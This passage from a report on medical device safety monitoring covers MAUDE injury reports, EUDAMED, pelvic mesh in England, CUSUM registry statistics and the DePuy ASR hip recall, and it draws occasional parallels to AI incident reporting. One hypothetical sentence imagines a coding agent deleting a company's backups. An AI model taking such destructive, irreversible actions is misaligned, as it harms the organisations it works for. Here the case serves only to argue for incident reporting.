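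Some of this may be honest confusion. If a patient dies during an operation in which a device jammed, a hospital employee who blames the illness might well choose "malfunction". But the rules require a death to be filed as a death even when nobody knows the cause, so that the person filling in the form doesn't have to decide what it was. The opposite mistake also happens. Babic and colleagues found two reports filed as deaths in their sample of AI devices, and in both the reporter had said the device was not to blame.

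Duplicate reports inflate the count. If a hospital, a patient and a manufacturer all report the same injury, MAUDE can show three events. Edwards defended its registry exemption as a way to prevent such duplicates. Abbott, which makes a device for leaking heart valves, said its registry data had no patient identifiers, so it could not tell whether it had already reported a case.

It is unclear how many duplicates MAUDE contains, and removing them isn't simple, as KFF Health News found with the 5.7 million released records. Its reporters counted each report number once, but some companies seem to have used the same number for several events, so this method probably removed real cases along with the duplicates. Someone adding up MAUDE reports could therefore count the same injured patient three times, or count 1,175 injured patients as a single case.

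The report counts also lacked a denominator, the number of times the devices were used. When KFF Health News asked about the 2.4 million glucose meter reports, FDA answered that about 10% of Americans have diabetes and that most of them use these meters several times a day. This is a fair point, because if 20 million people tested twice a day for 20 years, 2.4 million reports would come to about one for every 120,000 tests. But FDA offered no such rate, and its answer would be just as true if the meters were dangerous. The stapler counts also don't show how many staplers surgeons fired.

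### What injury reports are good at finding

Reports work best for detecting failures that should almost never happen. A handful of cases is then enough to justify an investigation, even if nobody knows exactly how many people used the device.

GAO describes one such signal, which involved a silicone endotracheal tube. These tubes go into a patient's windpipe to keep the airway open, often during surgery. FDA received reports that one model was failing to ventilate patients properly, and in 2022 it warned health care providers that the tube could block the airway and cause death. Two days later, the manufacturer sent customers a safety notice explaining what to do if a blockage occurred. That September, FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

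A registry that compared death rates might have taken years to detect this problem, or missed it entirely, because patients who need breathing tubes are often already very ill. The reports were useful because of their written accounts. A clinician who sees a tube become blocked can describe what happened, and a second clinician's description of the same thing makes coincidence much less likely.

Responding to the problem took longer than detecting it. Customers kept using the tube under updated instructions until July 2024, when the company told them to stop and remove it. By then the company had received 77 complaints, dating back to March 2020, of problems ranging from poor ventilation to brain injury and death.

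AI incident reports could be valuable in the same way. A few detailed accounts of a coding agent deleting a company's backups would be worth investigating even if nobody knew how many coding agents were running. Incident reports would be much less useful for showing whether a chatbot makes depression slightly worse, since many of its users would be depressed anyway.

### Europe's database in late 2026

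The EU has no working public equivalent of MAUDE. Its 2017 device law created EUDAMED, a database with six modules. The European Commission (2025) declared the first of them functional in November 2025, and four became mandatory on 28 May 2026. The four cover company registration, device registration, certificates, and market surveillance by national authorities. Manufacturers had until 28 November 2026 to register devices already on the market, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's notice *Mandatory Use of EUDAMED modules for medical devices* (2026).

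The incident module is not among the four. BASG's *EUDAMED*, a page from the Austrian regulator, lists it and the clinical studies module as still under development. BIVDA, a British trade association for makers of diagnostic tests, dates the incident module's mandatory use to the first quarter of 2027 in one notice and to the second quarter in another, which cites the Commission's published timeline.

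The public can therefore look up which devices are on the EU market, as MedTech Europe's *EUDAMED reaches a major milestone* explains, but not how often a device has hurt someone. The older database, Eudamed2, contains incident data, and national authorities have had to use it since May 2011. It is closed to the public, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance and vigilance*.

Finishing the incident module may not change this. When Dutch journalists asked whether the public or clinicians would see incidents as they can in MAUDE, the European Commission replied that it was still discussing what to disclose. Even notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, may get only a partial view. In July 2026 their European association, Team-NB, objected to a Commission proposal that would show each notified body the data on devices it had certified, but not the incidents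 involving comparable devices certified by others. Team-NB's *Transparency under the MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that notified bodies may end up relying on public databases from outside the EU. That would probably mean MAUDE, so they would be judging risk from American reports, with the same missing injuries and misfiled deaths.

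## What can a registry see that injury reports cannot?

A registry shows how many patients received a device, a number that injury reports lack and that is needed to calculate an injury rate. Staff record every patient at the time of the operation, whether or not anything later goes wrong. England had no comprehensive registry for pelvic mesh during the two decades when surgeons adopted it, which is largely why nobody knows how many women it injured.

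### Pelvic mesh in England

Pelvic mesh is usually made of polypropylene plastic. Surgeons use it to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs drop out of place, and stress incontinence, in which urine leaks when a woman coughs or exercises. The main product for incontinence, a strip called tension-free vaginal tape, went on sale in Britain in 1998. Inserting it was much quicker than performing the older operation, and within three years it was the most common surgery for the condition. Many women did well, but others developed chronic pain, repeated infections or nerve damage, or found that the mesh had worn through into another organ, sometimes years after the operation.

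In 2018 the government set up the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review, led by Baroness Julia Cumberlege, to examine mesh and two drugs. Its panel met more than 700 people, most of them women. *First Do No Harm* (2020), its report, usually called the Cumberlege review, says the panel could not establish how many women had received mesh, how many it had cured or how many it had harmed, because the health system did not have those figures.

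English hospitals kept records of these operations, but the main national dataset counts treatments, not patients, and leaves out private care. Analysts also can't properly identify a new operation in the data until it has its own code. The tape got its code in 2006–07, about eight years after it went on sale. When NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, tried in 2018 to count women instead of treatments, critics pointed out that its audit had no private data and probably understated long-term complications.

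The women noticed the harm long before the health system did, but many could not get a doctor to believe them. They told the panel that clinicians had blamed their pain on the menopause or said it was all in their heads. When one woman asked her surgeon whether the mesh was causing her symptoms, he screamed at her to "stop listening to the media and those bloody women", and said he fitted hundreds of these devices a year and she was the only patient complaining.

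Suppose a surgeon has fitted 300 mesh tapes and 5% of the women, or 15, develop chronic pain. Some will go to their GP, some to another hospital, and some will never connect the pain with the operation. Surgeons often called the mesh a "tape" or "sling", and some women didn't know they had any mesh inside them. The surgeon might hear from one or two of the 15 and honestly conclude that the device was excellent.

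The Cumberlege review describes how such mistakes led to more of them. When doctors didn't recognise that mesh had caused a complication, professional awareness stayed low, so the next doctor was less likely to recognise one. Published research did little to correct these mistakes. Researchers tended to follow patients for a short time and ask about surgical results such as continence, so a woman who no longer leaked but couldn't sit down without pain would count as a success.

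The panel heard mainly from women who had suffered complications, and acknowledged the imbalance. Its evidence is good proof that severe harm happened and that doctors dismissed it, but it can't show how common the harm was, which a registry is designed to measure.

In October 1999 a voluntary body that assessed new procedures rated the tape suitable for research only. Ethicon, the manufacturer, challenged the rating, and three months later the body reclassified the tape as safe to use, relying on conference abstracts. It did not recommend collecting more data. In 2003 NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, recommended gathering safety data on the tape for at least ten years, preferably in a national registry. NICE had no power to enforce this recommendation, and it wasn't followed.

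The panel thought that following NICE's 2003 advice would probably have spared "many hundreds, perhaps thousands" of women. That is a guess, since nobody knows the complication rate. The advice also included leaving the surgery to experienced surgeons, which might have helped more than collecting data. But ten years of records would at least have made it possible to check the complication rate.

Three surgeons' societies eventually built their own databases because, as two of them told the panel, "no one else is doing it". Only members contributed, and they tended to be surgeons with a special interest in the operation, so their results were probably better than average. The societies also designed the databases around surgical outcomes and included few questions for patients.

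In July 2018 the panel recommended pausing the use of mesh for stress incontinence, and the government accepted immediately. The panel made the recommendation after listening to women whose accounts had been available for years, not because of new data.

England's current mesh registry began collecting data in March 2025, 22 years after NICE asked for one. According to NHS England's *Pelvic Organ Prolapse and Stress Urinary Incontinence Registry (POPSUI)*, it records the patient, the surgeon, the hospital, the operation, the risk factors and the device. Every organisation that does these implant operations and provides NHS-funded care must submit data, including private hospitals with NHS patients. Submission is voluntary for privately funded care.

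The gap matters because clinics with poor results have the least reason to volunteer them. A bad implant would still show up if NHS surgeons also used it, but one used mainly by private surgeons could go unnoticed. Data collected from 2025 onwards also cannot establish how many women received mesh before then, a number needed to calculate their complication rate.

### The doubling rule

Some patients will need a repeat operation, called a revision, whatever implant they get, so having a registry isn't enough to identify bad implants. The UK's National Joint Registry, which holds data on hip replacements since 2003, compares each implant with others of its kind. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* (Begun, Kulinskaya and MacGregor, 2019) describes the registry's standard rule, which flags an implant as an outlier when its revision rate is twice the rate for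 its group.

The revision rate is the number of revisions divided by the total time that patients have had the implant. Suppose 500 patients have had a new hip for an average of four years, and surgeons have revised 40 of the hips. That is 40 revisions in 2,000 patient-years, or 2 per 100 patient-years. If similar hips have a rate of 0.8, the new hip's rate is two and a half times as high, and the registry flags it. Dividing by time makes the comparison fairer, since an implant that has been in use for ten years has had more time to fail than a recent one.

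Between 2009 and 2014, the registry flagged three hip stems, three cups and 17 combinations of stem and cup. The rule is simple enough for any surgeon to check, and a manufacturer can't easily dismiss a doubled failure rate as chance if enough patients have the implant.

The outlier test's main weakness is that it never flags an excess below its threshold. An implant that fails 1.6 times as often as its rivals could go into 50,000 people and still not count as an outlier. A single average rate can also hide a change over time. If a hip implant performs well for five years and then wears out, the early years pull down its average failure rate.

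### Adding up the evidence each quarter

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, can pick up smaller excesses. Engineers developed it to monitor factory production, and hospitals later adopted it for surgery. Instead of asking whether the overall rate has passed a line, analysts calculate a score for each period, usually a quarter, and keep a running total. In its simple form, the score is

X = O·ln(HR) − (HR − 1)·E

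where:

- O is the number of revisions observed in the quarter.
- E is the number expected if the implant is performing normally, given how many patients have it, how long they have had it, and things like their age and sex.
- HR, the hazard ratio, is the size of problem the analyst wants to detect. An HR of 1.5 means a revision risk 50% above normal.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The score X measures how much better a faulty implant would explain the quarter's figures than a normal one. If revisions happen independently, seeing O of them is HR^O × e^(−(HR − 1)E) times as likely with the raised risk as with the normal one. X is the logarithm of this ratio, so a positive score is evidence that the implant is faulty and a negative score is evidence that it is normal.

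Each quarter the analyst adds X to the running total and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The test raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit chosen in advance.

Suppose a hypothetical hip implant is expected to need 4 revisions each quarter, with HR set to 1.5 and the limit at 5. If surgeons report 9 revisions, the score is 9 × 0.405 − 0.5 × 4, or +1.65. Nine revisions are about five times as likely at the raised risk as at the normal risk, which is suspicious but not conclusive. If surgeons report the expected 4, the score is −0.38 and the total stays at zero.

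| Quarter | Total with 9 revisions a quarter | Total with 6 | Total with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.95 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.60 (alarm) | 1.73 | 0 |
| 12 | | 5.19 (alarm) | 0 |

With 9 revisions a quarter, the CUSUM total passes 5 in the fourth quarter. The hip with 6 revisions a quarter is failing at one and a half times the normal rate, so the doubling rule would never flag it. CUSUM flags it after three years.

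The floor at zero keeps an implant's good record from delaying the alarm when it starts failing more often. Suppose the hip had failed at the normal rate for ten quarters before failures rose to 9 a quarter. Without the floor, the total would have fallen to −3.8 before the rise, and the alarm would come after six bad quarters instead of four.

Choosing the limit is difficult. A low limit gives early warnings, but many of them are false. Each false alarm may frighten patients and push surgeons towards an implant that is no better. Begun and colleagues used simulations to set limits that kept the chance of a false alarm to about 10% over eight years for the two implants they tested. But in 2010 the registry recorded 282 brands of hip stem and cup. If each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 28 false alarms over eight years. The researchers say that monitoring hundreds of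 brands would need better methods for controlling false alarms.

E is also harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Begun and colleagues found that the risk of revision at different hospitals ranged from 0.38 to 2.28 times the average, after adjusting for patients and implants. An ordinary implant could therefore look dangerous because hospitals with a higher revision risk happened to favour it. Their preferred model accounts for this, but it delayed one alarm by three months and another by a year.

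### Would the test have given an earlier warning?

Begun and colleagues ran the test on National Joint Registry data up to the end of 2012. They chose two metal hip cups that the registry had already flagged and compared them with 113,772 operations in which busy hospitals had used popular implants.

| | DePuy ASR resurfacing cup | Biomet M2A-38 cup |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 1,734 | 764 |
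| Revisions by the end of 2012 | 301 | 51 |
| CUSUM alarm | Second half of 2009 | Between spring 2010 and spring 2011, depending on the settings |
| Registry's own flag | April 2010 | 2014 |
| Last implanted | July 2010 | June 2011 |

The test flagged the Biomet cup three to four years before the official flag, but the DePuy cup only about half a year before. Surgeons had revised 17% of the DePuy cups by the end of 2012, and almost any method soon detects a problem that large. Adding up weak evidence helps most in cases like the Biomet cup, which had fewer users and a smaller excess of revisions.

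The lead of three to four years would have spared few new patients, because the alarm came in the first half of 2011 with the researchers' preferred model, and surgeons had stopped implanting the Biomet cup by June of that year. It would mainly have helped people who already had the cup, whose doctors could have started checking them years earlier.

The researchers also had the benefit of hindsight. They tested implants already known to be bad, and they worked out what was normal from data running to the end of 2012, which nobody had in 2009. An analyst working at the time would have had a rougher estimate of E and might have got the alarm later. The study is good evidence that the registry's data contained a usable signal before the registry's rule picked it up, but weaker evidence about how much sooner a real monitoring team would have acted.

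### Mynx: a small excess in a common complication

The Mynx study was a fairer test, because the researchers set up the monitoring before they knew the answer. Doctors often open a blocked heart artery by going in through the large artery in the groin, and afterwards they have to seal the hole. Mynx is one of several implantable devices that do this, all of which carry a known risk of some bleeding.

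Mynx was already under suspicion when Resnic, Majithia and colleagues connected monitoring software called DELTA to a national American heart registry, as described in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety* (2017). They followed 73,124 patients who received Mynx between January 2011 and September 2013. Vascular complications, such as bleeding or a large bruise at the puncture site, affected 1.2% of them, compared with 0.8% of similar patients who received other closure devices. DELTA raised its first alerts within 12 months. The researchers then confirmed every alert in data from 48,992 later patients.

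Injury reports probably could not have revealed Mynx's higher complication rate. A doctor who used Mynx on 250 patients would see, on average, three complications instead of two, and would have no good reason to report the third as a device fault.

Doctors don't choose closure devices at random, and if they had preferred Mynx for frail patients, it would have looked worse than it was. DELTA therefore uses facts such as age, sex and diabetes to estimate how likely each patient was to receive Mynx. It then pairs each Mynx patient with someone who had almost the same likelihood but got a different device. Every quarter it repeats the matching with the new data and applies a stricter statistical test than usual, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

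Matching can only adjust for differences that the registry records. Majithia, Matheny and colleagues, in *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, note that the registry didn't record exactly where doctors had punctured the artery, which could affect bleeding. The second sample could have the same bias, so it doesn't remove this worry. Still, an excess of about 50% in a group this large is hard to attribute entirely to bias.

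Majithia and colleagues tested whether the alert could have come sooner by rerunning the analysis with patients from July 2009 onwards, as if monitoring had begun 18 months earlier. The alert then came in the third quarter of 2010, a year sooner than in the first study. Doctors implanted 24,949 Mynx devices during that year.

The paper estimates that a recall at the first alert might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications, which looks too high. In the rerun, the complication rate was 1.20% with Mynx and 0.73% with other devices, so all 109,857 Mynx patients had only about 516 more complications than they would have had with other devices. The paper's estimate probably includes every complication after the alert, even those that would have happened with another device. By the same arithmetic, the year gained would have avoided about 117 complications, provided hospitals had switched devices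 at once. That is still a real benefit from data the registry already held.

### Comparing registry flags with safety notices

Registries and manufacturers don't always warn about the same products. *Safety notices and registry outlier data measure different aspects of safety* (Hoogervorst, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compares 787 official safety notices from 13 countries about knee implants with the implants that four national registries had publicly named as outliers. In a safety notice, a manufacturer tells users about a problem and how to correct it.

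Of the 47 implants with a safety notice or a registry flag, 26 had both, 12 had only safety notices, and 9 had only a registry flag.

Where figures were available, the 12 implants had a median revision rate of 3.8% after ten years, against 8.2% for the ones with both warnings, so the registries did not simply miss them. The most common subject of the notices was manufacturing, packaging or shipping. If a company packs the wrong part in a box, surgeons need to know that day, but the mistake may never affect the implant's revision rate.

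The other 9 knees are more worrying because registries had found that they were failing unusually often, yet the researchers found no notice about them on any of the official websites. Some manufacturers may have published notices only on their own sites, which the search didn't cover. But a surgeon who relied on the official notices would not have learned of the problem.

Registry flags and notices did not come in a consistent order. Australia's registry flagged a knee implant called Score in 2013, and the earliest notice the researchers found dates from 2019. For another knee implant, Attune, the first notice came in 2015 and the first flag in 2023. A notice can follow a single alarming case, but a registry has to wait for enough operations. The Australian registry analyses an implant after 500 procedures, and the British one after 2,500. The Australian registry names many more outliers,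 and Hoogervorst and colleagues think its lower threshold is part of the reason.

### Why every record needs a device code

A registry can single out a faulty implant only if its records show exactly which implant each patient has. A brand name often isn't enough, because knee implants sold under one name may be cemented or uncemented, with fixed or moving parts, and these versions can perform very differently. The Nexgen knee, for example, has done well overall, but certain combinations that include one of its versions have had significantly higher revision rates.

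Orthopaedic researchers call this problem camouflage. For example, a brand might have 10,000 patients, 9,000 with a sound version that has a 4% revision rate and 1,000 with a faulty version that has a 12% rate. The brand as a whole would have 480 revisions, or 4.8%. That is only 1.2 times the normal rate, so the doubling rule would not flag the brand, even though one version is failing three times as often as it should.

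A unique device identifier is meant to prevent this. It is a code on the label that identifies the manufacturer and the exact version of the device, often with the batch or serial number. If the hospital scans the code during the operation, anyone who later receives the record can tell which device the patient has.

The product code is most useful when a patient's records are split between several providers. For example, a woman might receive an implant at one hospital, see her GP about pain, and have the implant removed at a second hospital four years later. Researchers can use her patient number to link the three records and see that an implant failed. But if the first hospital wrote only "mesh" or "knee prosthesis", they can't tell which product it was. Even with records like this for 10,000 patients, they would know that some implants fail but not which ones.

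Safety notices have the same defect. Hoogervorst and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a notice and a registry flag concerned the same version of a knee implant, because the notices rarely gave enough detail. Of their public sources, only the American recall database included product codes or unique identifiers.

In the United States, insurance claims for dispensed drugs have long included a standard code identifying the drug. Holtzman and Redberg (2025) report in *From Registry to Reality* that claims and health records still don't include device identifiers consistently, even for implants. Missing identifiers helped delay FDA's active surveillance system, which began work in December 2024 with two devices: a scope for examining the upper gut and a robotic device used in gallbladder surgery. Nearly a year later, the system had published no results.

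AI incident reports have the same problem. A report that names only a chatbot doesn't identify the model version behind it, which the developer may have changed the week before. Without a version number on each report, a faulty release could be hidden in an average with sound ones, much as a bad knee implant is hidden in the average for its brand.

### Who is missing, and what happens too late

A registry has to include nearly every patient to be trustworthy. If the hospitals that stay out have worse results, the implants they use will look safer than they are. The heart registry behind the Mynx study covers about 90% of the relevant procedures, but many others cover far less. A voluntary British register of pregnancies in women with epilepsy, which the Cumberlege review also examined, covered 30% of those pregnancies at its peak.

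Compulsory registration raises a problem of consent. The Cumberlege review proposed keeping two sets of records. A basic database would hold only a few facts about each operation, such as the patient's NHS number, the date, the surgeon and the device identifier, and the law could require these without asking the patient. A separate registry would hold details about pain, sex life or mental health, and patients would have to agree to join it. This seems a sensible compromise, because even if many women declined to join the registry, the health system would know how many had the implant and could find them if something went wrong.

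Some harms appear after a registry stops following patients. The Mynx data end when the patient leaves hospital, so a wound that reopened at home the next week would not be recorded. The epilepsy register followed babies for only three months after birth. One of the drugs it covers, valproate, causes physical defects in about 10% of children exposed to it in the womb, and developmental delay or autism in about 40%. A doctor can see many of the physical defects in a newborn, but the developmental problems may not be clear until the child starts school. The register would therefore have missed most of the children the drug harmed.

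Other harms are never recorded as an event. Joint registries count revisions, so a patient who lives with the pain, or whose surgeon thinks another operation is too risky, counts as a success. Counting removals would be a particularly bad way to measure harm from mesh, which is difficult and sometimes impossible to remove. Several women told the panel that they had gone abroad to have their mesh removed, so English records might not include those removals either. The obvious remedy is to ask patients how they are, but when the panel reported in 2020, the health service required this nationally only for hip and knee replacements, and nobody had yet designed a questionnaire for mesh complications.

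Basic facts about an operation are cheap to collect because the surgeon already writes them down, but questionnaires and years of follow-up cost more. One part-time nurse did most of the work of running the epilepsy register. Holtzman and Redberg add that, because resources are limited, someone has to decide when a registry's question has been answered and it can close.

Manufacturers can fund a registry, as they do the National Joint Registry through a levy. The Cumberlege review did not object to this in principle but called for funding to be completely separate from running the registry. The same reasoning counts against giving manufacturers voting seats on a registry's governing board. Their engineers may be the best people to explain why an implant is failing. But a company whose product is about to be named has an interest in waiting for another year of data, and in a technical discussion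 its argument for delay can sound like ordinary scientific caution.

A registry alert doesn't oblige anyone to act, and Majithia and colleagues observe that there is no settled response to one. With enough patients, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so they recommend deciding in advance how much excess risk should trigger action, with a lower threshold for deaths than for bruises. They also think regulators should tolerate very little extra risk from closure devices like Mynx, because for most patients a nurse could stop the bleeding by pressing on the artery instead.

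## Why did regulators act slowly once the evidence was in?

In September 2007, Australia's joint replacement registry told the country's regulator that surgeons were having to replace one version of the DePuy ASR hip unusually often. Regulators had the evidence in this case, whereas Philips had kept most of its complaints from FDA. Yet DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold the hip in Australia for another two years and elsewhere for almost three. About 93,000 people had received an ASR hip by the worldwide recall in August 2010.

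### The first warnings, 2006 to 2007

A conventional artificial hip has a metal ball that moves in a plastic socket. The plastic wears away, so younger and more active patients often need a second operation. DePuy made both surfaces of the ASR from cobalt-chromium metal. In theory, a film of fluid would keep them apart and they would hardly wear. The ASR came in two versions with the same cup. In the resurfacing version, the surgeon puts a metal cap on the top of the thighbone. In the other, the ASR XL, the surgeon replaces the top of the bone with a ball on a stem.

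The metal wore down in many patients. Cohen reported in *Out of joint* (2011) that the debris destroyed the soft tissue around the joint and that cobalt and chromium entered some patients' blood.

The Australian registry first noted a higher revision rate for the resurfacing version in its 2006 annual report, but the difference was not statistically significant. The registry's director, Stephen Graves, told a Senate inquiry that there was no formal process at the time for notifying the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), according to the Parliament of Australia's *High revision rates*. Waiting was reasonable at this point, because small early differences often disappear as more patients enter the data.

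By September 2007 the difference was significant. Surgeons had revised 5.2% of ASR resurfacing hips within two years, compared with an expected rate of about 1% a year. The ASR's revision rate was more than twice that of all other resurfacing hips combined, so the registry named the device as an outlier, as Graves recalls in *What is happening with hip replacement?* (2011).

Johnson & Johnson met the TGA the same month and offered to send surgeons a safety notice and to supply the resurfacing hip only to those who took extra training. The TGA agreed, and in October it told other countries' regulators about the plan, according to a timeline published by the Parliament of Australia.

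### Blaming the surgeons

The training plan was based on the assumption that surgeons were implanting the hip badly. According to the TGA's account in the Senate Community Affairs Committee's *Answers to Estimates Questions on Notice* (2014), its expert group of orthopaedic surgeons thought this was the likely reason for the failures, because the ASR was difficult to position.

Poor surgical technique was a plausible explanation for the failures, and the registry could test it. If it were correct, surgeons who did the operation often should have had better results, but Graves told Cohen that their failure rates were the same as those of surgeons who did only a few. DePuy had similar evidence. In 2007 one of its engineers presented results from patients whose surgeons had helped design the hip. Two years after surgery, 30% of the women and 7.5% of the men had markedly raised metal levels in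 their blood, but the engineer still blamed surgical technique.

Even if technique had been the cause, that would not have been a good reason to keep using the hip, because a hip that lasts only when an expert positions it perfectly is worse for most patients than one that tolerates small errors.

The training requirement reduced harm, though perhaps not in the way the TGA intended. By May 2008, 15 surgeons had stopped using the resurfacing hip because of the requirement, 16 said they would continue, and use had dropped sharply. But the requirement did not cover the XL, which Australian surgeons used almost four times as often. Graves told the inquiry that people did not immediately connect the resurfacing failures with possible problems in the XL, even though both had the same cup.

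### Eighteen months without a meeting

The registry told TGA in September 2008 that the XL was also an outlier. TGA's expert group had met in June 2008 and did not meet again until December 2009.

During most of that gap, TGA stopped processing the registry's flags while it reviewed whether its procedure was fair to manufacturers. The review ended in July 2009 and found that the procedure was fair. Fairness matters because a public warning can ruin a product and the registry might be wrong. But during the review, TGA could have kept examining the most worrying implants, which surgeons were still putting into patients.

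When the group finally met, it could discuss only 10 of a backlog of about 30 implants, because manufacturers had been slow to answer the TGA's questions. A manufacturer could therefore delay the review of its own product by answering late. According to the minutes, some members thought the TGA's actions had been "too weak and too slow".

In October 2009 the registry reported that the ASR XL hip was failing too often whichever stem surgeons used with it, and TGA told Johnson & Johnson that it would have to justify continuing to sell the hip. The company answered that falling sales had made the product unviable, and it withdrew both versions of the ASR in December, about two months after TGA's demand. TGA seems to have had enough influence over the company all along, but it took two years to use it.

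Injury reports would not have led to an earlier withdrawal. Australian rules treated each early revision as a reportable adverse event, but Johnson & Johnson had sent the TGA only 69 reports about ASR hips before December 2009. It sent another 332 between January 2010 and March 2011.

TGA also had no agreed point at which a flagged implant had to come off the market. It used the registry's doubling rule to choose which implants to look at, then discussed each one with its manufacturer. By 2011 the registry had flagged 76 joint implants, and TGA's process had led to the removal of 15 of them from the market. A TGA official, Dr Hammett, told the Senate inquiry that many of the others were useful devices and that withdrawing them all would not help patients.

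That is a good argument against automatic withdrawal, but regulators could set a rule that still lets the manufacturer make its case. For example, sales might stop after a second consecutive annual flag unless the manufacturer could explain the failures. Under that rule, Australian sales of the resurfacing hip would have stopped in October 2008, 14 months before the actual withdrawal. Sales of the XL would have stopped only two months early, because its second flag came in October 2009. To stop them sooner, TGA would have had to treat the shared cup as a reason to suspect both versions. An AI developer and its regulator could agree on a similar rule before a model's release, including how to treat later models built from it.

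### Why Britain waited

British regulators had several warnings before their own registry raised the alarm. Tony Nargol, a surgeon in north-east England, began finding destroyed muscle around ASR hips in 2007. A DePuy email about his cases expressed hope that published data would show "it is not a device related complication". In 2008 Nargol and a research colleague, David Langton, presented the cases of ten women with tissue damage and high metal levels. Representatives of DePuy and the MHRA, the British regulator, were in the audience.

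From January 2008 to March 2010, MHRA had an expert group on metal-on-metal hips that included representatives of two manufacturers. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce say they asked MHRA for the group's minutes and had received no answer when they published *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (2014). The group's summary report covered a range of metal-on-metal designs but left out the ASR. Without the minutes, outsiders can't tell whether the experts missed the problem or MHRA ignored their advice.

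In 2009 the National Joint Registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had revised 7.5% of ASR resurfacing hips within three years, the highest rate for any resurfacing hip. The national benchmark was 10% at ten years, usually read as 1% a year, so the ASR was failing at more than twice the benchmark rate. The MHRA did not restrict it. Members of the registry's steering committee later wrote that they had not been confident there was a problem until they had analysed the 2008 data. The cumulative sum test, applied in hindsight, would have signalled a problem in the second half of 2009.

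Sources disagree about when the registry formally told MHRA about the ASR. The steering committee members quoted by Wienroth and colleagues say April 2010, while *Recall of medical devices* (2010), from Singapore's regulator, HSA, gives May. The dates of the alerts that followed are clearer, and *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants Timeline* (2012), from New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, lists them.

| Date in 2010 | Who acted | What they told surgeons |
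|---|---|---|
| 4 March | DePuy | Smaller ASR hips have higher revision rates than expected; use the correct technique |
| 22 April | MHRA | Metal-on-metal hips in general can cause soft tissue reactions |
| 25 May | MHRA | Implant ASR cups according to the manufacturer's instructions, and follow up patients |
| 24 August | DePuy | It is recalling the ASR |
| 7 September | MHRA | Stop implanting the ASR and return unused stock |

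MHRA was therefore still giving advice about technique five months after the Australian withdrawal, and it told surgeons to stop only after DePuy's recall.

Nargol says MHRA was afraid of the company. The team met officials in April 2010, when it was seeing a 15% revision rate at five years. According to Nargol, the officials said they believed the team but couldn't ban the hip because they would be sued. MHRA told Cohen that the threat of legal action would never influence its decisions. No public record of the meeting settles the disagreement. Fear of a lawsuit would explain the vague alert that followed, but so would ordinary caution about a problem that might affect every metal-on-metal hip.

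Unpublished data from the British registry finally prompted the recall. Within five years, surgeons had revised 12% of the resurfacing hips and 13% of the XLs, compared with 2.9% of all hip replacements.

Britain had some reason to want its own figures, since surgeons and patients differ between countries. But a registry needs years of operations to produce them, and in that time more patients receive the suspect implant. Australia had demanded much less when it let the hip onto its market. Its regulator, TGA, accepted a certificate from BSI, a British certification company that MHRA oversaw, and had no duty to review the original test data. MHRA could reasonably have given Australian evidence of harm similar weight, at least once British three-year data pointed the same way.

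By contrast, France's health authority decided in June 2008 not to fund the resurfacing hip, given the alternatives and a two-year study in which 4.9% of patients had suffered fractures. DePuy had run the study because FDA required a clinical trial before it would approve that version. FDA never approved it, and DePuy withdrew its application in 2009. The XL reached American patients through the 510(k) route, without such a trial.

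The French authority had an easier decision than MHRA. To refuse funding, it only had to judge that other hip implants were a better choice. MHRA was considering whether to withdraw a product that was already on sale, which seems to have required much more certainty, even though the risk to patients was the same.

### DePuy's position

Wienroth and colleagues wrote in 2014 that DePuy had never accepted that the hip was defective, and a Johnson & Johnson lawyer took the same position in an American court in 2013. The company told Cohen that it had recalled the hip "at the appropriate time". It said it had already decided to phase out the ASR for commercial reasons, and that the data it had at the time showed a revision rate similar to those of comparable metal-on-metal hips. At the end of 2013, Johnson & Johnson offered an estimated $2.47 billion to settle with about 8,000 American claimants.

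The claim that revision rates were similar is hard to accept. De Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) found in the Australian registry's data that surgeons revised the XL significantly more often than other conventional metal-on-metal hips. The registry had been reporting a gap in revision rates between the ASR and other resurfacing hips since 2007.

DePuy's commercial explanation may also have slowed the response in other countries. The company said that sales ended at different times in different countries because its decision was not about safety. A regulator has no obvious reason to investigate when it hears that a product left another market because of poor sales.

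Researchers disagreed about why the hip failed. Wienroth and colleagues argue that journal articles from 2008 onwards had traced the wear to a design fault. Langton, for example, blamed the shallow cup, whose edge rubbed against the ball. Graves wrote in 2011 that the cause was still unclear. But to stop new operations, regulators needed to know only that the hip was failing much more often than others and that surgeons had something better to use.

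### What the delay cost

The five-year revision rates in de Steiger and colleagues' study make it possible to estimate the cost of delay.

| | ASR | Other hips of the same type | Extra revisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL (total hip replacement) | 9.3% | 3.4% | 59 |
| Resurfacing | 10.9% | 4.0% | 69 |

For every 1,000 patients who received an XL instead of another conventional hip, about 59 more needed a repeat operation within five years. Because the ASR figure is uncertain, the true number could plausibly be from 39 to 85.

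The number of avoidable operations depends on how many people received the hip during the delay. If DePuy sold its 93,000 hips at a steady rate from January 2003 to August 2010, about a quarter of them, or 23,000, went into patients after September 2008, when the TGA knew that both versions were outliers. At 59 per 1,000, that is about 1,400 avoidable operations within five years. The eight months between the Australian withdrawal and the worldwide recall would account for about 480 of them, though that figure is probably too high because sales were falling by then.

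These estimates also assume that the patients would have done as well as average with another hip implant. If surgeons chose the ASR for younger and more active people, some of the extra revisions would have happened anyway. But the estimates stop at five years, and Graves reported that the XL's revision rate had reached 13.6% by the sixth. They also leave out patients who had pain or tissue damage but no second operation.

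Patients could not protect themselves because nobody told them about the risk. One Australian woman received a resurfacing hip in November 2008, 14 months after the registry warned the TGA. She saw many doctors about her worsening symptoms and eventually recognised the cause from a television programme. By the time a surgeon removed the hip, two years after the operation, it had extensively damaged her bone and tissue.

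### When an alarm is false

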